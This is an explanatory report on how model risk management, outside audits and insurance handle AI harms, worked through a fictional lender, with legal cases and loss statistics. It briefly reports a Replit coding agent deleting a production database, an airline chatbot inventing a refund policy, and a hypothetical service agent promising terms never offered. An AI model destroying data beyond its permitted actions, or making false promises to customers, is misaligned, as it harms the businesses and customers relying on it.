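# Insurance, Independent Assurance and Model Risk Management for AI Harms

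## Three ways to deal with AI harm

Model risk management, independent assurance and insurance are three private ways to deal with the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) may cause. Model risk management is an organisation's own system for listing, testing, approving and monitoring the models it relies on, in order to prevent or limit harm. Independent assurance is an outside party's conclusion, based on evidence and stated criteria, which customers, investors and others can use to judge whether the organisation is really managing its risks. Insurance transfers part of the cost of any harm that still occurs to an insurer in return for a premium.

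Insurance, independent assurance and model risk management are all older than today's AI agents and chatbots. Marine insurance took its modern form in fourteenth-century Italy (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, 2026). Accountants have long audited company accounts. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, issued guidance on model risk in 2011 and replaced it in April 2026. Developers, who build AI systems, and deployers, who use them in their own businesses, can draw on all three.

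### An invented lender

A single fictional company will serve as the example throughout, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

The company is a lender with two AI systems. A credit-scoring model estimates how likely each applicant is to repay. A service agent talks to existing customers and can change their accounts. It is an AI agent, a system that plans and takes actions with little or no human approval of each step. The lender built it on a foundation model, which is a large general-purpose model. The lender buys this model from a developer, and many other companies use the same one.

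The agent holds 1,000,000 conversations a year. One in 20,000 causes a loss of $8,000, perhaps because the agent promises terms that the lender never offered. That makes 50 losses a year, totalling $400,000. There is also a 1% chance each year of a systematic fault, such as an update after which the agent misreads a whole class of contracts. The fault would affect 5,000 customers and cost $40 million, so its expected cost is also $400,000 a year.

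We assume for now that the lender pays in both cases. Air Canada has already had a loss similar to the small one, when it had to honour a discount that its chatbot had made up.

### Controlling the model

The lender pays for model risk management, and its own staff do most of the work. They start before a model goes live and continue for as long as it runs. The people who rely on the result are mostly inside the company: the managers who approve the model, the employees who act on its output and the board.

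Model risk management is the only one of the three instruments that acts on the harm directly. Better testing might halve the agent's error rate, which would reduce losses from 50 a year to 25. A cap on what the agent may promise without human approval would lower the cost of each error but not the number of errors.

The central activity is validation, in which people who did not build the model check whether it works as intended and where it stops working. For the scoring model, validators would question its data and assumptions and compare its predictions with later defaults. They normally do this before the model is first used. If the business needs the model sooner, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the sound course as limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely until validation is complete.

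Validators need the expertise to find a flaw in a model, the independence to report it and the standing to get the model changed. The Federal Reserve calls criticism from such people "effective challenge." A validator who finds a flaw but cannot delay the launch meets only part of that standard.

The Federal Reserve acknowledges that material risk can remain even after rigorous validation, and that vendors may not disclose their models' code, data and methods. The lender has this disclosure problem with its foundation model. It also has less official help with the agent than with the scoring model, because the 2026 guidance excludes generative and agentic AI.

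### A check that outsiders can rely on

The lender's managers may be sure of their controls, but a business partner or an insurer has only their word for it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders are right to distrust companies that assess themselves, given the record of self-assessment in other industries.

Assurance is meant to fill the gap. The AUASB, Australia's standard-setter for auditors, defines an assurance engagement as one in which a practitioner aims to gather enough suitable evidence to express a conclusion that raises the confidence of users other than the party responsible for the subject matter. *The five elements*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), sets out the three parties involved. Here they are the practitioner who does the checking, the lender who is responsible for the agent,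 and the intended users of the report.

The practitioner also needs criteria specific enough to test, such as "fewer than one conversation in 10,000 ends in an account change that the customer did not request", because nobody can check a claim as vague as "our agent is safe".

An audit is the main form of assurance. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to provide assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. They use "assessment" for any effort, however informal, to find out the properties of an AI system, so an afternoon of trying to trick the lender's agent is an assessment but not an audit. How much confidence an audit deserves depends on what the auditor could see and what they had to take on trust.

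Many people use the word "assurance" more loosely than this report does. In the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the firms that build or deploy an AI system can also carry out AI assurance on it. A supplier that advertises "AI assurance" may therefore mean its own testing, which is model risk management in this report's terms.

The organisation under audit commonly pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please it. The audit comes before outsiders commit themselves, such as when a business partner signs or an insurer agrees to cover the AI agent. It prevents harm only indirectly, when the company fixes what the auditor found. For example, Brundage and colleagues cite tests by British and American government institutes that found safety problems, which AI developers then fixed before release.

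An audit conclusion that was correct when it was made can also become misleading within days or weeks if the model, the software around it or its users change. The UK government reports that the quality of the services on sale is unclear and that companies under audit may withhold information, often to protect commercial secrets. The most basic misunderstanding is what auditors call the "expectations gap", the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees, such as the absence of fraud, and the narrower job the auditor took on.

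### Moving the cost

Insurance pools risk: each member of a large group gives up a small, certain sum in return for protection against a large, uncertain loss. The larger the group, the more predictable its total losses are. *A Regulator's Introduction to the Insurance Industry* (Klein, 2005) treats this pooling as the core of the business. In underwriting, the insurer decides whether to cover a risk, on what conditions and at what price. The policyholder pays in advance, and the insurer pays after a loss. The policyholder relies on the insurer's payment to stay solvent, and its creditors rely on it too.

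Four terms describe most of what a policy does.

The **premium** is the price of insurance. To set it, the insurer starts with the expected loss, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. It then adds its expenses, a profit and the cost of the capital it must hold in reserve.

The **deductible** is the part of each loss that the policyholder pays before the insurer pays anything. With a $100,000 deductible, the lender would pay for each of its $8,000 errors itself.

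The **limit** is the most the insurer will pay, and policies often set one limit for each claim and another for the whole year. With a limit of $25 million, the lender would have to pay about $15 million itself after the systematic fault.

An **exclusion** is a clause that removes a kind of loss from cover. Trout and colleagues advise insurers, for now, to exclude losses that arise when the provider of an underlying AI model fails. Under such a clause, the lender could collect nothing for a $40 million fault that came from the foundation model, even if it had paid its premiums.

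One problem with insurance is moral hazard, which means that policyholders take less care when someone else bears the loss. A fully insured lender, for example, has less reason to pay for good testers. Deductibles and limits partly remedy this by leaving some of the loss with the policyholder. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists other remedies, such as monitoring the policyholder and refusing claims when it breaks the policy's terms. Whether insurance makes companies more careful on balance is disputed.

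Adverse selection is the tendency of the riskiest customers to buy the most insurance when the insurer cannot tell them apart. Suppose half of all lenders can expect AI losses of $100,000 a year and the other half $300,000. An insurer that cannot tell which are which must charge everyone at least $200,000. The lower-risk lenders find that too expensive and leave, so the average loss among those who stay rises to $300,000 and the insurer must raise the premium to match. With more than two levels of risk, this process can repeat until the pool collapses, as Klein describes.

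### Harm that never becomes a bill

Harm and financial loss overlap but are not the same. Harm is damage to people or to things they value. The OECD's *Name it to tame it*, which proposes definitions for AI incidents, lists four kinds: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of legal duties that protect rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. A financial loss is money that somebody no longer has. The OECD notes that some harm is easy to measure in money, but other harm, such as psychological or reputational harm, is not.

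Insurance pays for harm only when someone has to pay for it. The *Glossary of Insurance Terms* from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, defines a claim as a policyholder's request for payment of a loss that the policy covers. Before the lender can make a claim, someone must notice the harm, trace it to the lender's AI and ask for money. The lender must also be liable for that money, and the policy must cover it.

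Suppose a lender's scoring model wrongly rejects creditworthy applicants from one part of town. They borrow elsewhere at a higher rate or give up on buying the house, and never learn why they were rejected. This may well violate their rights, but it produces no insurance claim, so the lender's premium does not change.

The user of an AI system can also suffer a loss, whether or not anyone else is harmed, as when a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database. First-party cover insures the policyholder's own losses, and liability cover insures what the policyholder owes to others.

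Harm that builds up slowly across a whole society is even harder to turn into a claim. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) compares such harm to climate change, a foreseeable risk that insurance markets still cannot absorb because it is collective, systemic and spread over time. The comparison is an analogy, not a measurement of AI losses, but the same reasoning applies to AI because there is no single event and often no single claimant.

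The other two instruments can also miss the rejected applicants. The Federal Reserve defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, so a lender that read the definition narrowly might never look for these applicants. An auditor would find them only if the audit criteria called for it. Because insurance claims can miss them too, a low number of claims is weak evidence that an AI system does little harm.

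### Two risks with the same average

On paper the lender's small errors and its systematic fault cost the same, $400,000 a year. They call for quite different treatment.

If the small errors occur independently of one another, their yearly number will vary around 50 with a standard deviation of about 7. In roughly 95 years out of 100, the lender will see between 36 and 64 of them and pay between $290,000 and $510,000, which is steady enough to budget for. Klein makes the general point that budgeting for near-certain losses is more efficient than insuring them, because the insurer would have to charge the $400,000 plus its own expenses and profit, and would pay only about $400,000 back. With 50 losses a year, the lender can also tell within a year if a repair to the agent has cut them to 25.

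The systematic fault costs nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $40 million in the other, so no single year's loss is close to the average of $400,000. The standard deviation is about $4 million, roughly seventy times that of the small errors. A lender that set aside $400,000 a year would need a century to save enough for one fault.

Ten years without a failure tell the lender little about whether its yearly risk is 1% or 5%, because the chance of such a run is 90% at the lower risk and still 60% at the higher. The lender therefore has to look for faults itself, by testing each update before release and then giving it to a few customers first. If an update affects only 500 of the 5,000 customers before someone notices a fault, the loss drops to $4 million. An outside auditor can check whether the lender follows this process, and insurance is meant for the losses that remain.

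Insurance will be expensive. Trout and colleagues explain that an insurer must hold much more capital against a more variable risk, even if the expected loss is the same. If an insurer covered 100 such lenders, each with an independent 1% annual risk of a fault, premiums equal to the expected loss would bring in $40 million a year, enough to pay for one fault. In about one year in four, there would be two or more faults.

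If all 100 lenders instead build on the same foundation model and the fault is in that model, the insurer faces a 1% chance of 100 claims at once, or $4 billion, and pooling does not reduce its risk. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider this concentration on a few foundation models the only genuinely new obstacle to insuring AI among those they examined.

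With the $100,000 deductible, the insurer doesn't pay for the small errors, and it pays for the big fault only if the policy treats the 5,000 losses from that fault as a single loss. If the policy counts them separately, each $8,000 loss is below the deductible and the insurer owes nothing.

| Instrument | Acts when | Paid by | Relied on by | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model risk management | Before launch and throughout use | The organisation itself | Its managers, board and staff | Harm to outsiders that never reaches its own figures; bought-in models it cannot inspect |
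| Independent assurance | Before outsiders commit themselves, then at intervals | Commonly the organisation under audit | Customers, investors, insurers, policymakers | Anything outside the criteria or the auditor's access; changes after the audit |
| Insurance | Agreed before the harm, pays after it | The policyholder, through the premium | The policyholder and those to whom it owes money | Harm that becomes nobody's bill; losses under an exclusion or above the limit |

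## Working out what could go wrong and who would pay

Someone other than the lender may bear the cost of its AI's mistakes, although we have assumed so far that the lender pays. The lender needs to know who would pay before it spends money on controls, audits or insurance. It can start by listing the ways its systems could cause a loss and asking who would bear the cost of each: the victim, the lender, the developer, an insurer or the public.

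### Listing the losses

In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) sort AI harm by three causes: the system isn't good enough for the job, its goals conflict with its user's, or someone misuses it. They expect liability under US law to fall mostly on developers and providers for the first two, and on users for misuse. Users can also be liable for harm from a system that isn't good enough if they knew, or should have known, its limits and still used it in an unreasonably dangerous way.

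A company can suffer AI-related losses even when its own AI makes no mistake. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) describes one such loss at a large retailer, which the insurer Allianz Commercial managed. The retailer ran its forecasting, inventory and warehouses with AI on a single platform. When the platform went down, warehouse staff had to work on paper, picked the wrong products and fell behind. Allianz attributes more of the loss to the retailer's dependence on AI than to the outage itself. In another case, criminals used a deepfake video call to trick an employee of the engineering firm Arup, which lost £20 million.

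The retailer and Arup lost their own money. Losses of this kind show up quickly in a company's accounts, and nobody has to sue. Claims by others can arrive years later, and the company can dispute them. The difference also affects which insurance policy might pay. The insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM describe four scenarios: a deepfake payment fraud, a data breach, a faulty output that harms a third party, and an outage at an AI provider. They write that each involves different policies but do not name them, as Hinton points out in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (2026).

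For the lender, the list might begin like this:

| Event | Who loses first | Route to payment | Who probably bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent promises terms the lender never offered | A customer | Misrepresentation or breach of contract | The lender |
| The foundation model is down for two days | The lender | Its contract with the developer | The lender, less any small refund |
| A deepfake of the finance director obtains a payment | The lender | Its own insurance, if it has the right policy | The lender or its insurer |
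| An update makes the agent misread 5,000 contracts | Customers | Claims against the lender, which then turns to the developer | Mostly the lender |
| The scoring model wrongly rejects people from one part of town | The applicants | Discrimination law, if they find out | The applicants |
| The developer trained its model on pirated books | Authors | Copyright law | The developer |

### Four routes to liability

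An injured person needs a legal reason why someone else should pay. Four such reasons are likely to matter most to a company that uses AI, though the details differ between countries.

**Negligence** means taking too little care. Weil and colleagues describe the US version as a duty to use reasonable care to prevent foreseeable physical injury. This duty covers injuries caused by a delivery robot more readily than a lender's mistakes, which mostly cost people money.

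Under **product liability**, a commercial seller is liable for injuries from a defective product even if the seller was careful. Courts have to decide whether an AI system is a product or a service before they can apply this rule.

**Misrepresentation** means telling someone something false on which they reasonably rely. **Breach of contract** means failing to keep a binding promise. The same conversation can lead to either claim, but the amounts differ. Suppose the agent offers a customer a $100,000 loan at 3% when the lender's real rate is 5%, and the customer turns down a rival's offer of 4%. If the agent's offer is a binding contract, the customer can ask for the 3% loan, which would save them $2,000 a year compared with the real rate. If it is only a false statement, the customer can ask to be put where they would have been without it, with the rival's 4% loan, which would save them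 $1,000 a year.

### An airline and its chatbot

The best-known ruling on a company's liability for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The answer linked to a page where Air Canada ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within days, but got no refund.

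Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission." The tribunal said that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. It found negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the reduced fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

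The ruling is well known but narrow. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision. Air Canada also defended itself badly. It gave no information about how the chatbot worked, and it relied on contract terms that it never submitted, so the tribunal held that it had not proved a contractual defence. Moffatt had a screenshot of the conversation, which made the false statement easy to prove. A company with a clear disclaimer and good test records might do better. The lender should still assume that it will answer for what its agent tells customers, and keep the conversations and test results.

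### Software as a product in Europe

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) establishes that software is a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and names AI systems as an example. The new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament. The 1985 rules continue to apply to older products.

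A victim does not have to show that anyone was careless, but does have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. This could be hopeless when AI is involved, so the directive makes proof easier and does not require the victim to explain how the AI system works. If a defendant fails to hand over relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the defendant can then try to prove the contrary.

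A manufacturer also remains liable for defects that later updates under its control introduce. When a faulty component makes a whole product defective, the victim can claim the full amount from either the product's manufacturer or the component's. The lender would probably count as a manufacturer, since the definition includes a company that develops a product for its own use.

Even so, the directive would do little for the lender's customers. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. If the agent destroyed a customer's family records, the customer might have a claim. But neither financial loss alone nor discrimination triggers liability under the directive. The rejected applicants and the customers affected by the $8,000 errors would therefore have to rely on other laws.

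### What the developer's contract leaves to the lender

When the fault lies in the foundation model, the lender would want to recover its losses from the developer, but its contract probably limits how much it can recover. OpenAI's standard business terms cap the company's total liability at what the customer paid in the twelve months before the event, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Anthropic and other developers offer comparable terms. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re says such contracts typically contain no promise about how well the model will perform.

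Suppose the lender pays the developer 20 cents per conversation for a million conversations a year, or $200,000. If a fault in the foundation model cost the lender $40 million, the lender could recover at most $200,000, or 0.5% of its loss. Under this contract, the developer would lose little from a fault that could ruin the lender.

Copyright is an exception, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to protect business customers against intellectual property claims. The lender therefore has a promise of help if an author sues it over the model's output, but not if a customer sues it over a false promise or an applicant sues it for discrimination.

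A small lender cannot expect to negotiate much better terms. CSIS reports that even large companies accept terms from AI developers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because so few developers sell frontier models. CSIS also sees a reasonable motive for the caps, because a developer that cannot estimate its own risk cannot responsibly take on its customers' risks too.

A liability cap in a contract binds the companies that signed it, but an outsider can still sue the developer. The EU directive forbids any contractual limit on what a company owes an injured person. In the US class action *Mobley v. Workday*, the plaintiffs are suing a vendor of hiring software for alleged algorithmic discrimination, but not the employers that use the software.

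### What the loss records contain

The lender wants to know how often each event on its list happens. The most useful recent attempt to count them is *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND. They examined the AI Incident Database and the Database of AI Litigation, both public, along with insurers' filings and state laws. Hinton summarises the results in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (2026).

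Misinformation and deepfakes accounted for 599 (84%) of 713 public incidents involving generative AI. Of 249 lawsuits over generative AI, 150 (60%) concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models. The remaining 114 incidents and 99 lawsuits cover everything else, including all those involving service agents, hiring tools and medical chatbots. The incidents and lawsuits come from separate databases, so these figures can't be used to calculate how often an incident ends in court.

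Companies that merely use AI "barely register in the data yet," according to Sellers in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (2026). These companies may have few losses, or their losses may not be identified as AI-related. Allianz says that insurers record many AI losses as cyber, product liability or management liability claims, and that most insurers are not set up to track the role of AI. Employees may also use AI tools without approval, so nobody knows a tool was involved. Allianz accepts that confirmed losses are still fairly low, but thinks they are a small part of the total. As an insurer, it has a commercial interest in that view, though the labelling problem is real.

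*Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) reports that US lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to Testudo, a company that sells AI insurance. CSIS describes this as growth in the cumulative total, which can never fall. The total in 2025 was almost eleven times the total in 2021, but we can't work out the number of lawsuits from the percentage alone. If the count began at 20, it reached about 216, and if it began at 100, it reached 1,078. Wolfe Research puts the number of AI-related consumer lawsuits against US businesses in 2025 at roughly 800, but that figure covers a different set of cases, so we can't use it to work out Testudo's starting count.

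Even simple counts of incidents differ. For 2025, Hinton cites 453 from a project at MIT, while CSIS cites 362 from Stanford's AI Index. Both totals rose by about half in a year, but part of the rise may come from wider use of AI or more press attention. To turn a count into a rate, the lender would also need to know how many conversations or decisions went well, which these databases don't record.

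The databases also miss errors a company refunds and disputes it settles before anyone sues. They count Moffatt's C$812 and a billion-dollar settlement as one case each. The lender will learn more about its small errors from a few months of its own complaints and refunds than from any of these public sources. Neither its own records nor the public sources will give it a usable probability for the systematic fault.

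### Companies that cannot pay

A right to compensation is worth little if the company that owes it cannot pay. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when its possible liabilities exceed what it could pay. Such a company also has less reason to prevent harm.

Imagine a smaller lender with the same 1% annual chance of a $40 million fault, but with only $5 million in assets and no insurance. Better testing would remove the risk for $150,000 a year, which is less than the $400,000 of expected harm it would prevent. But the lender can lose at most $5 million, so its own expected loss is just $50,000 a year, and it would be $100,000 a year better off without the tests. Its managers may still pay for them out of conscience or to protect their jobs and the company's reputation, but fear of liability alone gives them too little reason to do so.

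The problem arises only with large losses. Even the smaller lender can pay for an $8,000 error in full, so it has a normal incentive to prevent one. The same reasoning applies to people who misuse AI. Weil and colleagues point out that the threat of a lawsuit is unlikely to deter terrorists, because courts can rarely reach their assets.

A company's ability to pay can also shrink quickly. If investors value an AI company at $1 billion, that value reflects the profits they expect, not cash the company could pay out. Many lawsuits at once can destroy those expectations just when victims need the money. If the company then goes bankrupt, victims with unpaid claims have to share what is left with other creditors, unless an insurer or another defendant pays.

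The largest developers have far more money but relatively little insurance. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Anthropic has agreed to pay five times as much, $1.5 billion, to settle a single copyright case over pirated books. The available cover is therefore small next to the possible claims, though Anthropic's settlement doesn't show how much OpenAI itself will owe.

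CSIS says that Anthropic is paying the settlement from its own balance sheet. Econofact reports only that Anthropic is using some of its own funds and that the exact share is unclear. Either way, a company can have too little insurance and still be able to pay. Both developers have also considered setting aside money to insure themselves, which may help them pay a claim but transfers none of the risk to anyone else.

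No developer is wealthy enough to pay for every possible harm. Weil and colleagues mention possible damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars, for instance if an AI system controlling critical infrastructure failed. Almost any company would be judgment-proof against a loss that large, meaning it could not pay the full damages. This is one argument for compulsory insurance.

### Where claims run out

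Some victims go uncompensated even when the company responsible is rich. Suppose the agent wrongly adds $3 to the bills of 200,000 customers. The total is $600,000, more than its $8,000 errors add up to in a year, but no customer will sue over $3. The lender keeps the money unless a regulator or a class action combines the claims.

Other harm is discovered too late for victims to claim compensation. Under the EU directive, victims have three years to sue after they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

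In a paper whose abstract Robinette reproduces, the legal scholar Mark Geistfeld writes that many of his colleagues think it will usually be infeasible to prove negligence or a defect when an opaque AI system causes harm. They conclude that companies selling AI should pay for the injuries it causes even without such proof.

Geistfeld objects that stricter liability could leave people worse off. Many victims already have health insurance, so the seller's liability insurer would often cover the same injury a second time, and customers would pay for both policies. He accepts that stricter liability might make AI safer, but doubts that the added safety is always worth the extra cost to customers. His objection is weaker for a wrongly refused loan, since people do not usually have insurance against that.

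When nobody can make a successful claim, the victims bear the cost, or the public shares it through hospitals and welfare payments. The EU directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for cases in which the liable company is insolvent or no longer exists.

Liability insurance cannot fill these gaps, because it pays only what the policyholder legally owes. Even a policy with a $100 million limit and no exclusion for AI would pay the rejected applicants nothing if they had no workable claim. Weil and colleagues observe that liability rules drive the demand for insurance in many industries. If a legislature made companies liable for less, premiums would tend to fall even if the AI did just as much harm. The lender has to rely on its own controls for harm that never leads to a claim.

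## Managing model risk inside an organisation

The standard procedure for controlling models comes from banks, which use models to grant loans, value securities and decide how much capital to hold. In 2000 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued guidance that concentrated on validation. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7, extended the guidance to the rest of a model's life, from the first design to daily use. A shorter text, SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026, but SR 11-7 is still the better manual because it explains each step in more detail.

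A model can do damage because it is wrong or because people use a sound model for something it doesn't suit. The lender's credit model might predict defaults well among salaried borrowers but badly among the self-employed. If the lender built it for salaried borrowers, the mistake lies with whoever used it on other borrowers.

For the credit model, the whole procedure would look like this:

| Step | What the lender decides | What record it keeps |
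|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Whether a tool counts as a model, and who answers for it | An entry with purpose, inputs, permitted uses, responsible people and validation dates |
| Materiality | How much scrutiny the model deserves | A rating and the reasons for it |
| Development testing | Whether the model is ready for validation | Data sources, test plans, results, rejected alternatives |
| Validation | Whether the model works, and where it stops working | A report on defects, limits and necessary repairs |
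| Approval | Full use, limited use or rejection | A decision with its conditions, and a deadline for every exception |
| Monitoring | Whether to keep, adjust or rebuild the model | Regular performance reports |
| Vendor checks | Whether a bought-in model suits the lender's own customers | The vendor's evidence, the lender's own tests, a plan for losing the vendor |
| Internal audit | Whether the procedure works and staff follow it | Findings for the board |

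### From the inventory to a finished model

A model missing from the inventory gets none of the later checks. Under the 2011 guidance, the inventory covers models in use, under development and recently retired, and one person or unit keeps it for the whole bank. The entries for inputs and outputs are important because they show which models depend on each other. If the lender's pricing tool and its forecast of bad debts both use the credit model's output, an error in the credit model affects all three, and nobody who reviews the models one at a time will notice.

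Materiality depends on exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much of the business depends on the model's output, which the lender can often measure in money. If the lender uses the credit model to decide on 10,000 loans a year at $20,000 each, the annual exposure is $200 million. Purpose is what the lender uses the model for, and deciding who gets a loan matters more than deciding who gets a newsletter. The Federal Reserve separates both from a model's inherent risk, which comes from its complexity, assumptions and data quality, so a very simple model can be highly material.

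If the lender rates the newsletter model immaterial, it only has to keep the model on the list and watch for changes in how it is used. Watching for changes is easy to neglect, but the rating no longer applies if the marketing team starts using the model to choose who is offered a larger loan.

The model's builders then write down what it is for and test it. They might build the credit model on loans from 2021 to 2024, setting aside a random tenth for a first test. Loans from 2025 are a second, harder test, because the economy and the applicants have changed. The builders also try extreme inputs, such as an applicant with no income or a very high income, to find where the predictions stop making sense. They have to document all this well enough for someone new to the model to understand it. The 2011 guidance acknowledges that people who know a model well may not see the point of documenting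 it, and tells banks to give them an incentive to do so.

### Validation

Validators first assess whether the model is conceptually sound by reviewing its design, assumptions and data. They can use sensitivity analysis, in which they change an input slightly and measure the effect on the output. If a 1% cut in an applicant's income raises the predicted chance of default from 4% to 9%, the model is unstable. They can also compare the model's results with those of another model, such as a credit bureau's scoring model. A close match is evidence that the model is sound, though both models may share a flaw.

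Once the model is in use, the lender monitors it. Overrides, where a loan officer overrules the model, provide information with little extra work. If officers overrule the model often, or if their choices regularly turn out better than the model's, it probably needs rebuilding. Complaints from managers are less reliable because, as the 2011 guidance warns, people who use a model rarely challenge a result that benefits them.

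The third part of validation, outcomes analysis, compares predictions with what happened. Suppose the credit model gave the 10,000 borrowers an average 4% chance of defaulting within a year, so the lender expected 400 defaults, but 480 borrowers defaulted.

Some of the difference could be luck. If borrowers default independently of one another, the standard error, which is the typical size of a chance deviation, is

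√(10,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 20 defaults.

The excess of 80 defaults is about four standard errors. Chance alone would produce an excess that large less than once in 10,000 years, so the lender has to act. If each default costs $10,000, the excess costs $800,000, twice as much as a year of the service agent's small errors.

A faulty model is harder to detect in a small portfolio. A lender with 500 loans and the same faulty model would expect 20 defaults and see 24. The standard error of the default count is about 4.4, so the lender could not tell the fault from bad luck.

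Assuming that defaults are independent is also a strong assumption, because a recession pushes many borrowers into default together. Suppose the true default rate typically moves half a percentage point up or down with the economy. The standard error then rises from 20 to about 54, and the gap shrinks to 1.5 standard errors. The lender has still lost the $800,000, but it can no longer be confident that the model is at fault.

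It can find out more by splitting the loans into groups. Say 2,000 of them came through a new broker:

| Source of loan | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker | 2,000 | 80 | 150 | 8.0 |
| Direct | 8,000 | 320 | 330 | 0.6 |
| All | 10,000 | 400 | 480 | 4.1 |

A recession would have raised defaults in both groups, so this pattern points to the broker's customers, who were not represented in the data used to build the model. Raising every prediction by a fifth would correct the total but leave the predictions for both groups wrong. The model would predict 96 defaults among the broker's customers, when there were 150, and 384 among the others, when there were 330. It would be better to stop using the model for the broker's loans until someone has rebuilt it for them.

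Results like these take a year to arrive, and longer for some loans, so the guidance also recommends early warning measures. An obvious one for the lender would be the share of borrowers who miss their first payment.

Outcomes analysis of a lending model covers only the applicants who were approved. However long the lender waits, it will not learn whether the people it rejected would have repaid. If the model wrongly rejects applicants from one part of town, its record on approved loans can still look excellent. The lender could approve a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off and track whether they repay, but it would have to want this information enough to accept some extra defaults.

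### Approval, limits and bought-in models

Under the 2011 guidance, if validators find significant deficiencies in a model, the bank should either not use it or use it only under very tight constraints until the deficiencies are fixed. If they are too deep to fix, the bank should reject the model. If risk staff let the business use a model before its validation is complete, they should set a deadline for completing the validation. For the lender, a sensible approval might cover only direct loans of up to $30,000 to salaried borrowers.

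The lender might also add a safety margin, for example by treating every 4% risk as 5%. The Federal Reserve and OCC accept such margins but warn against using them as an excuse not to improve the model. A margin that looks cautious today may be too small after the market changes.

A lender puts bought-in models through the same steps, but with less information. The vendor should explain the design, supply test results and state where the product doesn't work well. Without the code, the lender relies more on sensitivity analysis and comparisons with other models. It must also track results among its own customers, since a fraud detector that worked for a large card company may do badly at a small lender. The lender also needs a plan in case the vendor withdraws the product or goes out of business.

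Internal auditors check the model risk management process and do not repeat the validations. They look for models missing from the inventory, overdue validations and limits that nobody enforces, and they ask whether the validators have good reason to report what they find. An auditor who has helped to validate models should not take part in this assessment. Internal auditors work for the company, which is one reason to bring in outside auditors.

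### The lighter American approach

SR 26-2 keeps most of these steps but is much less demanding of banks. The 2011 definition of a model covered any quantitative method that used theories and assumptions to turn data into estimates, while the 2026 definition covers only "complex" ones. Besides generative and agentic AI, the new guidance excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation, and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them.

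The agencies expect the guidance to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to a smaller bank with many or complex models. Supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act if poor model management breaks the law or is an unsafe or unsound practice. According to the consultancy Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, the agencies also dropped the annual review of each model and the explicit duties of the board.

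There is a good case for this. A small bank with a few simple models gains little from reviewing each one every year, and a validator who spends a week on a trivial spreadsheet has a week less for the credit model. Some small banks seem to have read the old guidance too strictly. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the agency had to explain in 2025 that it did not require community banks to validate models annually. The consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) predicts that banks which rank their models well and oversee vendors credibly will deploy new models faster and more safely than banks that treat model risk management as a compliance exercise. CRA sells advice on the new guidance, but the point about wasted effort does not depend on its prediction.

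One argument against the 2026 text is that its definitions leave out risks the agencies recognised in 2011. The agencies then singled out spreadsheets and other user-built tools as particularly prone to model risk. They also defined model risk as the potential for "adverse consequences", including damage to a bank's reputation, whereas the 2026 definition covers only financial consequences. A bank now has more freedom to decide which of its models are material, and it saves money whenever it decides that one isn't. Validators may also lose some influence, because it is now less persuasive to warn an impatient manager that the bank's examiners would object to a missing validation.

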